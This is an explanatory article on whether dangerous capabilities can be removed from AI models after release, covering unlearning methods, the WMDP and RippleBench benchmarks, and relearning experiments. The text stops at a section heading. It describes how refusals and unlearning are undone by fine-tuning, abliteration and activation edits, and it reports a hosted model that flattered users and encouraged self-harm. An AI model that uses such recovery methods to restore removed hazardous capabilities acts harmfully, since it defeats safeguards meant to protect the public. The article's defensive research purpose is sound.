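# Edit-Closure: Can a Frontier AI Capability Be Fixed After Release?

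## What would it mean to close off an AI capability after release?

In AI research, a capability is a task that a model can perform, such as translating a contract or finding a flaw in software, together with how well the model performs it. Developers test a new model's capabilities before they release it, but they miss some. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with guidance from over 100 experts, note that even developers often find it difficult to predict which capabilities a model will acquire. A dangerous capability, such as giving real help with breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon, may therefore be discovered only when the model is already in use. The developer then has to find out whether it can still take the capability away, and from whom.

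Such a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model outputs for a given input. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. No part of the file is labelled "chemistry" or "French". Training spreads related concepts across the same weights, which is partly why Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a study from the AI company Reflection, had trouble deleting one skill without harming related ones. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. They can also change the weights again by training the model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning.

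### Degrees of release

A developer's options after release depend largely on who holds the weights. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs, and users only send requests and receive answers. The host can watch for abuse, add a filter, close an account or quickly replace the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, copy or alter them, and pass them on.

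*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. The company could not do this for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

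*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Five situations matter for a developer who wants to undo something.

A model may be in internal use only. No outsider has it, and the developer can retrain it or delete it at will.

The developer may then let in trusted partners, and at this stage it still knows every user by name. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai judged its model GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks and gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. The US company Anthropic likewise launched its model Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

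Anyone who signs up can use a public service, either through a chat application or through an API, which lets other programs send requests. Some companies also let API customers fine-tune a model, so these customers can change how a hosted model behaves without having its weights.

Downloadable weights come next, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", but most developers publish neither the training data nor the training code. Some also attach restrictive licences, though the weights still work for someone who ignores the terms.

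Finally, weights can leak. A thief who copies a closed model's weights has everything they would get from downloading an open model's, and the developer may not know who the thief is. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. News reports use the word "leak" more loosely. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who gained access to a hosted model, reportedly by guessing its online location. A host can cut off that kind of access.

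Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but nobody can close an open one, so a model can move along this scale in only one direction. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-linked safety organisation, and Z.ai, which itself publishes open weights.

### Declining, blocking and removal

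Companies and journalists mean quite different things when they speak of "fixing" a model. To see the difference, suppose a developer decides its model must no longer write Perl, an old programming language for handling text and files. Proud and Fram used Perl as a harmless stand-in for skills too dangerous to experiment with.

The developer could train the model to refuse requests for Perl programs by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests, each paired with a polite refusal. A user who asks for a script to rename holiday photographs would then get a reply saying that the model cannot help with Perl. This is called refusal training, and it does not remove the skill. A jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, may still produce the script. Proud and Fram note that someone who holds the weights can strip the refusals with a small fine-tuning run, because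 the capability is still in the weights.

The developer could instead leave the model alone and block Perl in the system around it. A safety classifier, a smaller model that reads requests or outputs, stops whatever looks like Perl before it reaches the user. Such a change to the surrounding system is a patch. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, has safeguards of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and other topics go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. The safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos users, so the blocked abilities are all still there. For a downloaded model, a block gives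 very little protection, since the user can run the weights without it.

Removal means changing the weights so that the model cannot write working Perl even when it attempts to and nothing blocks it. This is usually called unlearning, and it is the hardest of the three to verify. Proud and Fram ran the edited model's programs against test suites, because a model can keep producing text that looks like Perl after the code has stopped working. Failing those tests shows only that the model did not write working code under those conditions. Some internal representation of Perl may survive for a later attacker to build on.

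The word "unlearning" adds to the confusion. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers apply it to refusals, outside filters, edits that merely make certain outputs less likely, and edits that scramble the model's internal activity on certain topics. They would reserve the word for a stricter idea from privacy law and data protection, that the model should end up approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without a specified set of documents.

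That standard suits a deletion request better than it suits a dangerous skill. If a developer removed every Perl file from the training data and retrained, the new model might still write passable Perl from what it learned from Python, Bash (a command-line language) and general programming books. Yoon and colleagues accept this, since their definition allows a capability to stay if the retrained model also has it. A developer worried about misuse cannot accept it, and so needs a criterion about the capability itself.

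### A definition of closure

The term "edit-closure" has no settled use in the literature. Here it, or "closure" for short, means that a capability stays below a stated level under every further edit, prompt or combination of tools within a stated budget. A model that declines, or seems to have forgotten, the day after a fix does not necessarily meet this definition, because other people may still be able to get the capability out of it later.

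Proud and Fram do not use the term, but they give a formal criterion that captures most of it. Write θ₀ for the weights before the fix and θ for the weights after it. The fix has to satisfy two conditions at once:

ΔU_retain(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε

max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ, over all attacks a in A(B) and all formats f in F

The symbols have the following meanings.

- ΔU_retain is the loss of abilities that the developer wants to keep, and ε (epsilon) is the most it will tolerate. In the Perl experiments the model's pass rates in Python and Bash could each fall by less than 0.10, and its average prediction error on ordinary text could rise by less than 0.05 nats, a unit of log-probability.
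- a is an attack, which takes the fixed weights and changes them again, and A(B) is the set of all attacks that cost no more than the budget B. Fine-tuning is one kind of attack. Another is abliteration, an edit to the weights that disables refusal.
- f is a way of putting the question, and F is the set of all the ways under consideration: an open question, a multiple-choice list, a yes-or-no query. Formats matter because a model that fails one may pass another. Some of Proud and Fram's edited models refused every direct question about capital cities and could still pick the right city from a list.
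- cast is the rounding that happens when a developer publishes or serves a model. Training usually keeps each weight at 32-bit precision and the released file at 16-bit, and the rounding can wipe out small changes, whether the developer made them or an attacker did.
- M_f is the model's score on the unwanted capability in format f, and τ (tau) is the highest score that the developer will accept.

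Either condition is trivial to meet alone, but it is hard to find an edit that meets both. Overwriting the weights with random numbers reduces the Perl score to zero, along with every other score, while leaving the weights unchanged preserves every capability, including Perl.

The word "max" makes the second condition strict. The condition depends on the best result that any attacker gets with any format, so one success among a thousand failures breaks it. Testers can therefore refute a claim of closure with a single example, but they cannot prove closure through failed attempts. Proud and Fram say that where they failed to recover a capability, the failure holds only for the budgets and formats they tried.

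The choice of τ also matters a good deal. In one set of runs, the goal was to halve the model's original Perl pass rate. That is a sensible target for an experiment, but it would be a poor one for weapons advice, because a user whose model succeeds half as often can often ask again.

The criterion assumes an attacker who holds the weights. For a hosted model, the set A(B) is much smaller, since an outsider can send prompts, attach tools and perhaps fine-tune through the API, but cannot access the weights directly. A filter might then keep the capability outsiders obtain below τ, even though the weights still have it in full. This closure lasts as long as the filter works and the weights stay on the server.

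### Why closure needs a budget

No edit can make a capability unrecoverable for everyone. As Proud and Fram observe, an attacker with enough computing power can discard the edited weights and train a new model, so no edit can force an attacker to spend more than that would cost. For leading models the cost is hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, though a smaller model may be enough for one particular skill. Most attackers will find a cheaper route. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the practical aim is to make this sufficiently onerous. A claim such as "Perl is closed" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attacker's resources, as in the testable claim "Perl is closed to anyone with fewer than 500 example programs and a thousand dollars' worth of computing."

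In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose a "gold standard" for how large the budget should be. Restoring a capability to the edited model should take about as much work as creating it in a model that never had it. Suppose a model that has never seen Perl needs 10,000 examples to learn it. If the edited model relearns Perl from 8 examples, the edit has hidden the skill and removed very little of it. If the edited model also needs about 10,000, the removal is effectively complete.

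The gold standard is demanding, and Shah and colleagues think that lesser progress is still worth having, particularly for closed models behind an API. But an edit could meet the standard in full and still leave the skill easy to restore. The standard compares the edited model with one that lacks only Perl, and a model that writes good Python and Bash would probably pick up Perl quickly. The closer a dangerous capability is to useful ones, the more likely it is to be easy to restore. The developer can then make the attacker's work harder only by giving up some of the neighbouring skills, which means accepting a larger ε.

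For open weights, the budget B has to reflect the means of the most capable person willing to do the work and publish the result, not those of the average user. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse sits mainly with well-resourced actors. Setting B at a modest level offers no protection against those actors. Tse and colleagues add that one maliciously altered copy, once shared, can reach a large number of users.

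### Where a capability can survive

An edit changes one set of weights, and a capability that was in a released model can persist in four places.

A capability can persist in the edited model itself, whether behind a refusal, in a format nobody tested, or in a form that a little training revives. Proud and Fram's criterion covers only this case.

A capability can persist in older copies and derivatives of a model. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but takedowns do not affect copies on private machines or other sites. A corrected version helps only where people install it, and those who want the dangerous capability have no reason to. People also release derivatives with the safeguards removed. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged this way, according to Stokel-Walker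 (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

Other developers' models may have the same capability. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), when OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological risks, and leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. Two government bodies have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts recent open-weight models level with closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, found in *Assessment of Z.ai's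 GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open-weight model, released in June 2026, has cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. A developer that removed such a skill from its own model in February would have kept it out of open circulation for about four months.

A capability can also persist in public knowledge. Perl has manuals, textbooks and decades of published code, and editing a model changes none of them. Shah and colleagues observe that knowledge, like model weights, is hard to secure once it is public. A person can learn from this material directly, or paste the manual into the prompt of a model that no longer writes Perl unaided. If the model has strong general programming skills, it may well be able to write the script using the manual. How far the same holds for a dangerous capability depends on how much of it people have written down, and how much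 consists of the practical troubleshooting that documents tend to leave out.

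## How is a capability removed from a model's weights, and what else is lost?

Developers who want to remove a capability usually fine-tune the model again. They assemble a forget set of texts that represent what the model should lose, and a retain set that represents what it should keep. Then they adjust the weights to minimise a loss function, a formula that scores the model's behaviour on both sets as a single number. The main methods differ in which loss function they use. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would be more direct, but it usually costs too much for a large model.

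### Gradient ascent

In ordinary training, a language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training works out which small change to the weights would lower this loss and makes that change, over and over. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set, changing the weights so that the loss rises. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to minimise as

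L_GA(θ) = E[log π_θ(y|x)]

π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to text y after prompt x, and E is the average over the forget set. Minimising L_GA makes the unwanted text less and less likely.

Training in reverse on a text is meant to remove the knowledge that training on it put in, but L_GA is based on a logarithm, which has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a phrase from one in ten to one in a hundred lowers L_GA by 2.3, and cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million lowers it by another 2.3. The method therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the phrase, which damages the model's other abilities. General performance soon drops to zero and the model outputs gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. In one of their tests, forgetting was best after six training steps and then got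 drastically worse. A developer could stop early, but the right moment varied from case to case with no discernible pattern.

According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, gradient ascent also sends the weights along a new path instead of retracing the one training took, and it leaves the underlying representations largely intact. Developers commonly add a second term that rewards good predictions on the retain set. This helps, but it did not prevent the collapse in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

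### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), changes the formula so that the pressure eases as the text becomes unlikely. It borrows from a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps only the rejected ones. Every text in the forget set counts as a rejected answer. The loss is

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E[log(1 + r^β)], where r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

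The reference model π_ref is the model before the edit, so r starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. The developer chooses β, a positive number that controls how soon the gradient weakens as r shrinks. Unlike L_GA, this loss cannot fall below zero.

The effect is easiest to see in the size of each step. An NPO step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight for each text:

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

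With β = 1, the weight W starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 when a text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Texts that the model no longer produces therefore barely affect the calculation. If β is close to zero, W stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the classifier's weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, but NPO only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

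The experiments used TOFU, a dataset of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open-weight model, was trained on all 200 and then edited to forget some of them. An edit passed if a statistical test could not distinguish the edited model's responses from those of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. When the target was 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed while largely preserving other abilities. With tuned settings, it passed even at 90%. When asked about a forgotten author, the model gave fluent wrong answers, whereas models trained to reply "I don't know" tended to give that reply to common-sense questions too.

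TOFU's setting makes removal easier, though, because nothing else in the model depends on the invented authors and the developer has every text that mentions them. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill from a finished model has neither advantage.

### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO both work on a model's outputs, while representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on its activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. A model is a stack of layers, and for every token, each layer passes a long list of activations to the next layer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU to scramble that list when the text is about a hazardous subject.

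The developer picks one of the earlier layers and draws a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout. Training then runs forget texts through the model and measures how far the activations at the chosen layer lie from a target point in that direction:

L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

M_updated(t) stands for the edited model's activations at token t, and c sets how far out the target lies. Training also runs retain texts through both the edited model and an untouched copy, and measures how far apart the two sets of activations are:

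L_retain = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

The full loss is L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets the importance of preservation. Li and colleagues used an α between 350 and 1,600, and changed weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

On hazardous text, the later layers then receive abnormally large activations and cannot process them properly. The size matters more than the direction. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards what the model would compute if it were a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that steering in a random direction worked equally well at the same size. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) later concluded that the target must be larger than the model's normal activations on the forget texts. Its variant, Adaptive RMU, therefore replaces the fixed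 c with a multiple of those activations' measured size, so the developer has less to tune.

RMU may suppress hazardous knowledge when certain words appear, rather than erase it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU models as highly sensitive to keywords, with activations distorted for every token after a hazardous concept appears. A harmless question containing one of these keywords could trigger the same distortion. Li and colleagues themselves suspected that editing three layers might obscure knowledge more than remove it.

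### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing is more targeted. Rank-one model editing (ROME), published by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022, changes one fact by changing one weight matrix, W, in a middle layer. It treats W as a lookup table. When a sentence mentions the Space Needle, the layer receives a vector k, the key, that represents the landmark. Multiplying k by W gives the value, a vector that encodes what the model associates with the landmark.

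To make the model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris", the editor first searches for a value v that would produce this answer, and then rewrites the table so that the old key leads to the new value:

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v, and the formula gives the change that disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible overall. The added matrix is called "rank one" because it is the product of two vectors. Among ROME's successors, MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once, and AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave a sample of other facts unaffected.

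A developer can use such an edit to remove an association by choosing a value that produces a wrong or empty answer. But the edit affects only that association, and only in one direction. Someone who asks for a famous landmark in Seattle may still get the Space Needle as an answer, because that prompt starts from a different key.

Knowledge editing rests on the hope that a developer who finds where a piece of knowledge is stored can delete it without harming related knowledge. Proud and Fram tested this with newer methods that split weights into components, and their results show no clear advantage from locating the knowledge first. On a very small model, they looked for components whose removal would suppress one of 34 facts and spare everything else, but none of their six settings worked. On facts about film directors, deleting the located components lowered accuracy from 90% to between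 66% and 70% before facts about other films began to suffer. RMU, a method that doesn't locate knowledge first, lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points, but Proud and Fram did not check whether an edit that large stayed within their limits on damage.

### From facts to skills

A fact has a subject, a relation and an object, so an editor can write it down, list its rewordings and test each one. The ability to find software flaws is much harder to define. Finding a flaw involves reading unfamiliar code, working out what its author assumed about the input, and looking for an input that breaks the assumption. Most of this is ordinary code comprehension, which no single key in a lookup table represents.

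Developers specify a skill to remove by collecting examples of it. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-hosting site GitHub for terms associated with hacking. A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and the researchers kept passages that scored at least 9. RMU was supposed to remove whatever these passages had in common, which includes both hacking technique and the general style of technical writing about code. A skill learned mostly from other material, such as bug reports or programming courses, may hardly appear in the collection.

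It is also harder to stop the edit at the right moment. Proud and Fram could stop multi-layer edits without collateral damage more often when removing film facts than when removing Perl, though they used different settings for the two.

### The WMDP benchmark

Testing whether an edit has removed hazardous knowledge requires questions about that knowledge, but publishing them could spread it. Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to avoid this problem. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of over $200,000. The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, and experts removed anything they judged sensitive. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

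A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need. Helping to build a weapon also requires combining that knowledge into a working sequence of steps, so a high score does not show that a model can do it. Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions were a fair proxy by using 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive. One model's scores on these were similar to its public scores, both before and after RMU.

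They applied RMU for biology and cybersecurity to three open-weight models of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the edit. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The last two columns show scores on the MMLU subjects closest to the removed material.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
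|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU removed roughly 80% to 90% of each model's margin over guessing on the hazardous questions, while overall MMLU scores fell by no more than two points, a striking result for early 2024. LLMU, an older method that relies partly on gradient ascent, did far worse on Zephyr-7B. After the edit, the model still scored 59.5% on biology, while its MMLU score fell to 44.7% and its conversation rating dropped from 7.33 to 1.00.

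The overall MMLU score does not show which subjects were damaged most, however. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B fell to or near the guessing level in ordinary virology, so they lost more of their margin above chance there than on the hazardous biology questions. College biology scores fell by only one to five points. The edit thus removed introductory virology, which medical students need, along with the material it targeted.

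Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers off the edited models' activations, to check whether any of the knowledge remained. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. The team also ran an automated jailbreak on the original and edited versions of Yi-34B. It succeeded against the original in under 50 steps, while the edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500, but this test covered only two prompts.

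*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* retested RMU models within the year and restored them to nearly their original performance. Li and colleagues had already reported that further training undid the edit, but they excluded this threat because they had hosted models in mind. In 2026, Proud and Fram applied RMU to geography facts in 24 configurations, all of which exceeded their limits on collateral damage. After the deepest edits, the models were much worse at ranking possible completions, but their answers to yes-or-no questions still identified the right place every time. Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

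### How far the damage spreads

The virology scores show damage in one subject close to the target, and the overall MMLU score averages over subjects that are mostly unrelated to it. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure damage to the topics in between. It takes the term "ripple effect" from research on knowledge editing, where it refers to facts that follow logically from an edited one. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as a sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. *RippleBench* widens the term to cover any unintended change in related knowledge.

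The ripple effect is a curve showing how much accuracy the edited model has lost at each distance from the target. Each point is the original model's accuracy minus the edited model's, averaged over all concepts at that distance. A precise edit would give a curve that is high near distance zero and then falls quickly.

To build the test, Rinberg and colleagues had a language model name the topic of each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 seed topics. For each seed, they retrieved the 1,000 nearest Wikipedia articles, ranked by text similarity. The model then wrote a total of 352,961 multiple-choice questions from facts in those articles. For the seed "Influenza B virus", the nearest articles cover other influenza viruses, followed by rhinoviruses and then herd immunity. Unrelated entries such as "Lists of films" appear beyond about the 500th place. The ranking is rough, and the nearest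 neighbour of the herbicide Agent Orange is a music album of the same name. But when human judges compared a topic very close to the seed with one far away, they agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time.

Rinberg and colleagues ran eight unlearning methods through this test on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All eight reduced accuracy most on topics near the target and less on more distant ones. With Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains the model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. Accuracy stayed well below the original even on remote topics with GradDiff, which widens the gap between the training loss on forget texts and on retain texts, and with TAR, which trains the model to withstand later fine-tuning. Earlier evaluations of the same methods on MMLU had shown only minimal drops in accuracy.

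The curves for ELM and RMU looked nearly the same on other base models, so a developer could learn a method's typical side effects on one model before using it on another. This evidence comes from models with 7 to 34 billion parameters (individual weights), which are small by current standards.

RippleBench also found that accuracy fell much less on questions about topics right next to the WMDP items than on the WMDP items themselves. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the concept in place. The choice of training texts may contribute to the gap, since Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from the papers behind the WMDP questions. Some of the gap may also reflect difficulty, because questions written from Wikipedia are probably easier than those written by biosecurity experts. Even so, a low WMDP score is weak evidence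 that the model has lost a whole subject. An edit can remove too little of the target and still damage distant topics.

### Dual use

Some of this damage comes from the removal method. Removing one concept may weaken another that often appears in the same documents, even if neither depends on the other, and a better method could separate them. Other damage comes from the subject matter. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose. Removing that information would also take it away from everyone who uses it for something else, while leaving it in would let the model combine it harmfully again.

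Li and colleagues ran into this problem when designing RMU. They had collected general biology papers to serve as a retain set, which might have protected the model's knowledge of virology. They used unrelated Wikipedia text instead because RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. If the two were similar, the model might relearn what it was supposed to lose. They did not try to remove the chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities.

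Someone also has to decide what counts as hazardous, since no loss function can settle that. WMDP includes 228 questions on viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genetic material into cells and that gene therapy depends on. Li and colleagues included these questions because they judged that broad public access to this knowledge brings little benefit and could do real harm, but a hospital researcher might well disagree.

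The overlap is even greater in cybersecurity. A maintainer must find a flaw before repairing it, and finds it in much the same way as an attacker. They differ mainly in what they do afterwards, and an edit to the weights can hardly separate the two uses. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggest serving the edited model to ordinary users and the unedited one to approved security professionals and virologists. This requires a host who controls access, and it leaves the capability intact in the unedited model.

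Dangerous projects in biology and hacking usually require many linked steps, so Proud and Fram propose disrupting the model's ability to get from one step to the next instead of removing individual facts. They have not tested this yet. The edit could also harm the model's ability to plan long chains of steps, which is a useful general skill, and a user who already knows the order of the steps could ask about each one separately.

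## Does a removed capability stay removed?

A low score right after an edit shows that the model now does badly on one test. The capability may still be in the weights, where a different question, a little more training or a later edit could bring it out. To check, researchers usually fine-tune the edited model on a few examples and measure how much of the old performance comes back. They call this relearning.

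If ten short texts restore a model's knowledge of a subject it first learned from a huge training set, most of that knowledge must have survived the edit, because ten texts are too few to teach it.

### Relearning from unrelated text

An early test of this kind used text with no hazardous content. In 2024, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* compared three altered copies of Zephyr-7B. One was altered with RMU, one with NPO, and one was trained to decline hazardous questions through direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of refusal training. The experimenters fine-tuned each copy on ten examples from the retain set. The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions answered correctly. Guessing scores about 25%, and the original model scored 64.4%.

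| Method | After the edit | After ten unrelated examples | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9 | 57.0 | 80% |

The RMU model was easier to restore than the DPO model, though it should have been harder if unlearning went deeper than refusal. The NPO model was the hardest to restore, but NPO had also lowered the model's general MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point, so some of NPO's durability may reflect broader damage. With 1,000 unrelated examples, all three copies regained the whole subject.

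The experimenters also restored the RMU model's performance without training it, by cancelling certain directions in its activations while it ran. It then scored 64.7%, slightly more than the original model. Because this adds no information about biology, the edited weights must still have held nearly all the knowledge the test measures.

Later work confirmed the pattern. In a November 2025 interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and judged technical safeguards for open-weight models immature. Barez and colleagues note that the weakness also affects hosted models if customers can fine-tune them. Since harmless data can be enough to reverse unlearning, a customer might accidentally restore a model's knowledge of a removed subject.

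### Recognition without recall

Most of this evidence was overall benchmark scores, but Proud and Fram looked at individual facts and working programs. Their November 2026 study used public models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters, most often Qwen3-8B. Its harmless stand-ins were Perl, geography, and made-up facts about film directors. They wanted a method that removes a capability from a finished model, keeps it removed even when an attacker has the weights, and spares neighbouring skills. None of the methods they tried did all three.

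In the geography experiment, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about capitals and cities, and to give a plausible wrong place name if someone removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, then suggested candidate answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa for the capital of Canada. For each candidate, Proud and Fram asked the edited model a yes-or-no question and measured how strongly it favoured "yes". When the list included the right answer, the edited models favoured it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the unedited model. The edited models could still recognise answers they could no longer produce.

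An attacker would have gained nothing from this trick. Across all 159 questions, including those where the small model never suggested the right place, the edited models chose correctly 83.7% of the time, while the small model's most frequent suggestion was right 85.2% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the facts were still in the weights, but not that the leak was useful. The trick would be more useful for a question where people can list the plausible answers but cannot tell which is right.

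The film experiment supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Proud and Fram used a defence designed to mislead attackers about which direction in the activations produces refusal. Five of the twelve models they prepared passed the initial checks, and an attack then cut refusals in those five from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%. After the attack, the five models named the right director in 0% to 46% of test questions, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence, but they ranked the right director first among four names 94% to 99% of the time. Some of the gap between naming and ranking comes from the experiment's design, because Proud and Fram kept only attacks that left ranking accuracy at 90% or more and measured the two abilities on different questions. They also did not try to recover the names.

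For a capability such as writing code, recognition helps an attacker less, because nobody can list all the plausible programs and ask the model about each.

### Deep edits and shallow edits

Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and tested the model repeatedly during the edit on 33 Perl problems, with four attempts at each. Before the edit, 93.9% of the attempts succeeded. The rate fell slowly for more than 360 training steps. Then, between steps 367 and 373, it dropped from 45.5% to 11.4%. To express this as a share of the original skill, they used

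L = 1 − (pass rate now / original pass rate)

which rose from 0.52 to 0.88 in those six steps. A developer who wants to remove about half the skill and stop there would have to stop at almost exactly the right moment.

With RepNoise, which pushes activations on the target material towards random noise, the drop was even faster. In all eight runs, the loss of working Perl jumped in a single step from 0.55–0.64 to 0.76–0.93. Later in those runs, the model's pass rate in Bash fell by 0.20 to 0.25, about twice the permitted amount.

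The probability that a model assigns to correct Perl solutions would be an easier warning signal to measure, but it was a poor guide to how much working Perl the model had lost. When this probability reached the same threshold, the RepNoise models had lost at least three-quarters of their working Perl, while the NPO models had lost only 8% to 15%. In another five runs, Proud and Fram tested whether the model still recognised correct code during an all-layer edit, and used the result to decide when to stop. Three of the five runs damaged Bash before reaching the Perl target. After Proud and Fram added Bash to the retain set, all five new runs damaged Bash first. The two sets of runs took place separately and were scored with an earlier version of the grading software, so they do not show that adding Bash made the problem worse.

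Editing a single layer was much easier to control. With RMU on layer 6 alone, Perl performance declined smoothly, and the failed programs still looked like Perl. All five runs reached the target without exceeding the damage limits, while edits to more layers did so in at most two of five. Proud and Fram chose layer 6 with hindsight, and the wider edits also differed in strength and position, so the number of layers may not be the only cause of the difference.

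All five single-layer edits then failed under attack. Fine-tuning on eight Perl examples restored at least half of the lost performance each time. In these experiments, the edits that stopped cleanly were too shallow to last, and the deeper ones usually damaged other skills.

A defence against one attack also gave little protection against another. Proud and Fram trained some models to keep refusing with the refusal direction removed from their activations. Under an attack of that type, those models still refused at least 88.8% of the time, while ordinary refusal training failed completely. Eight steps of fine-tuning overcame both kinds of training. A developer therefore has to test a fix against attacks that the fix was not designed to stop.

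### Changes that disappear in rounding

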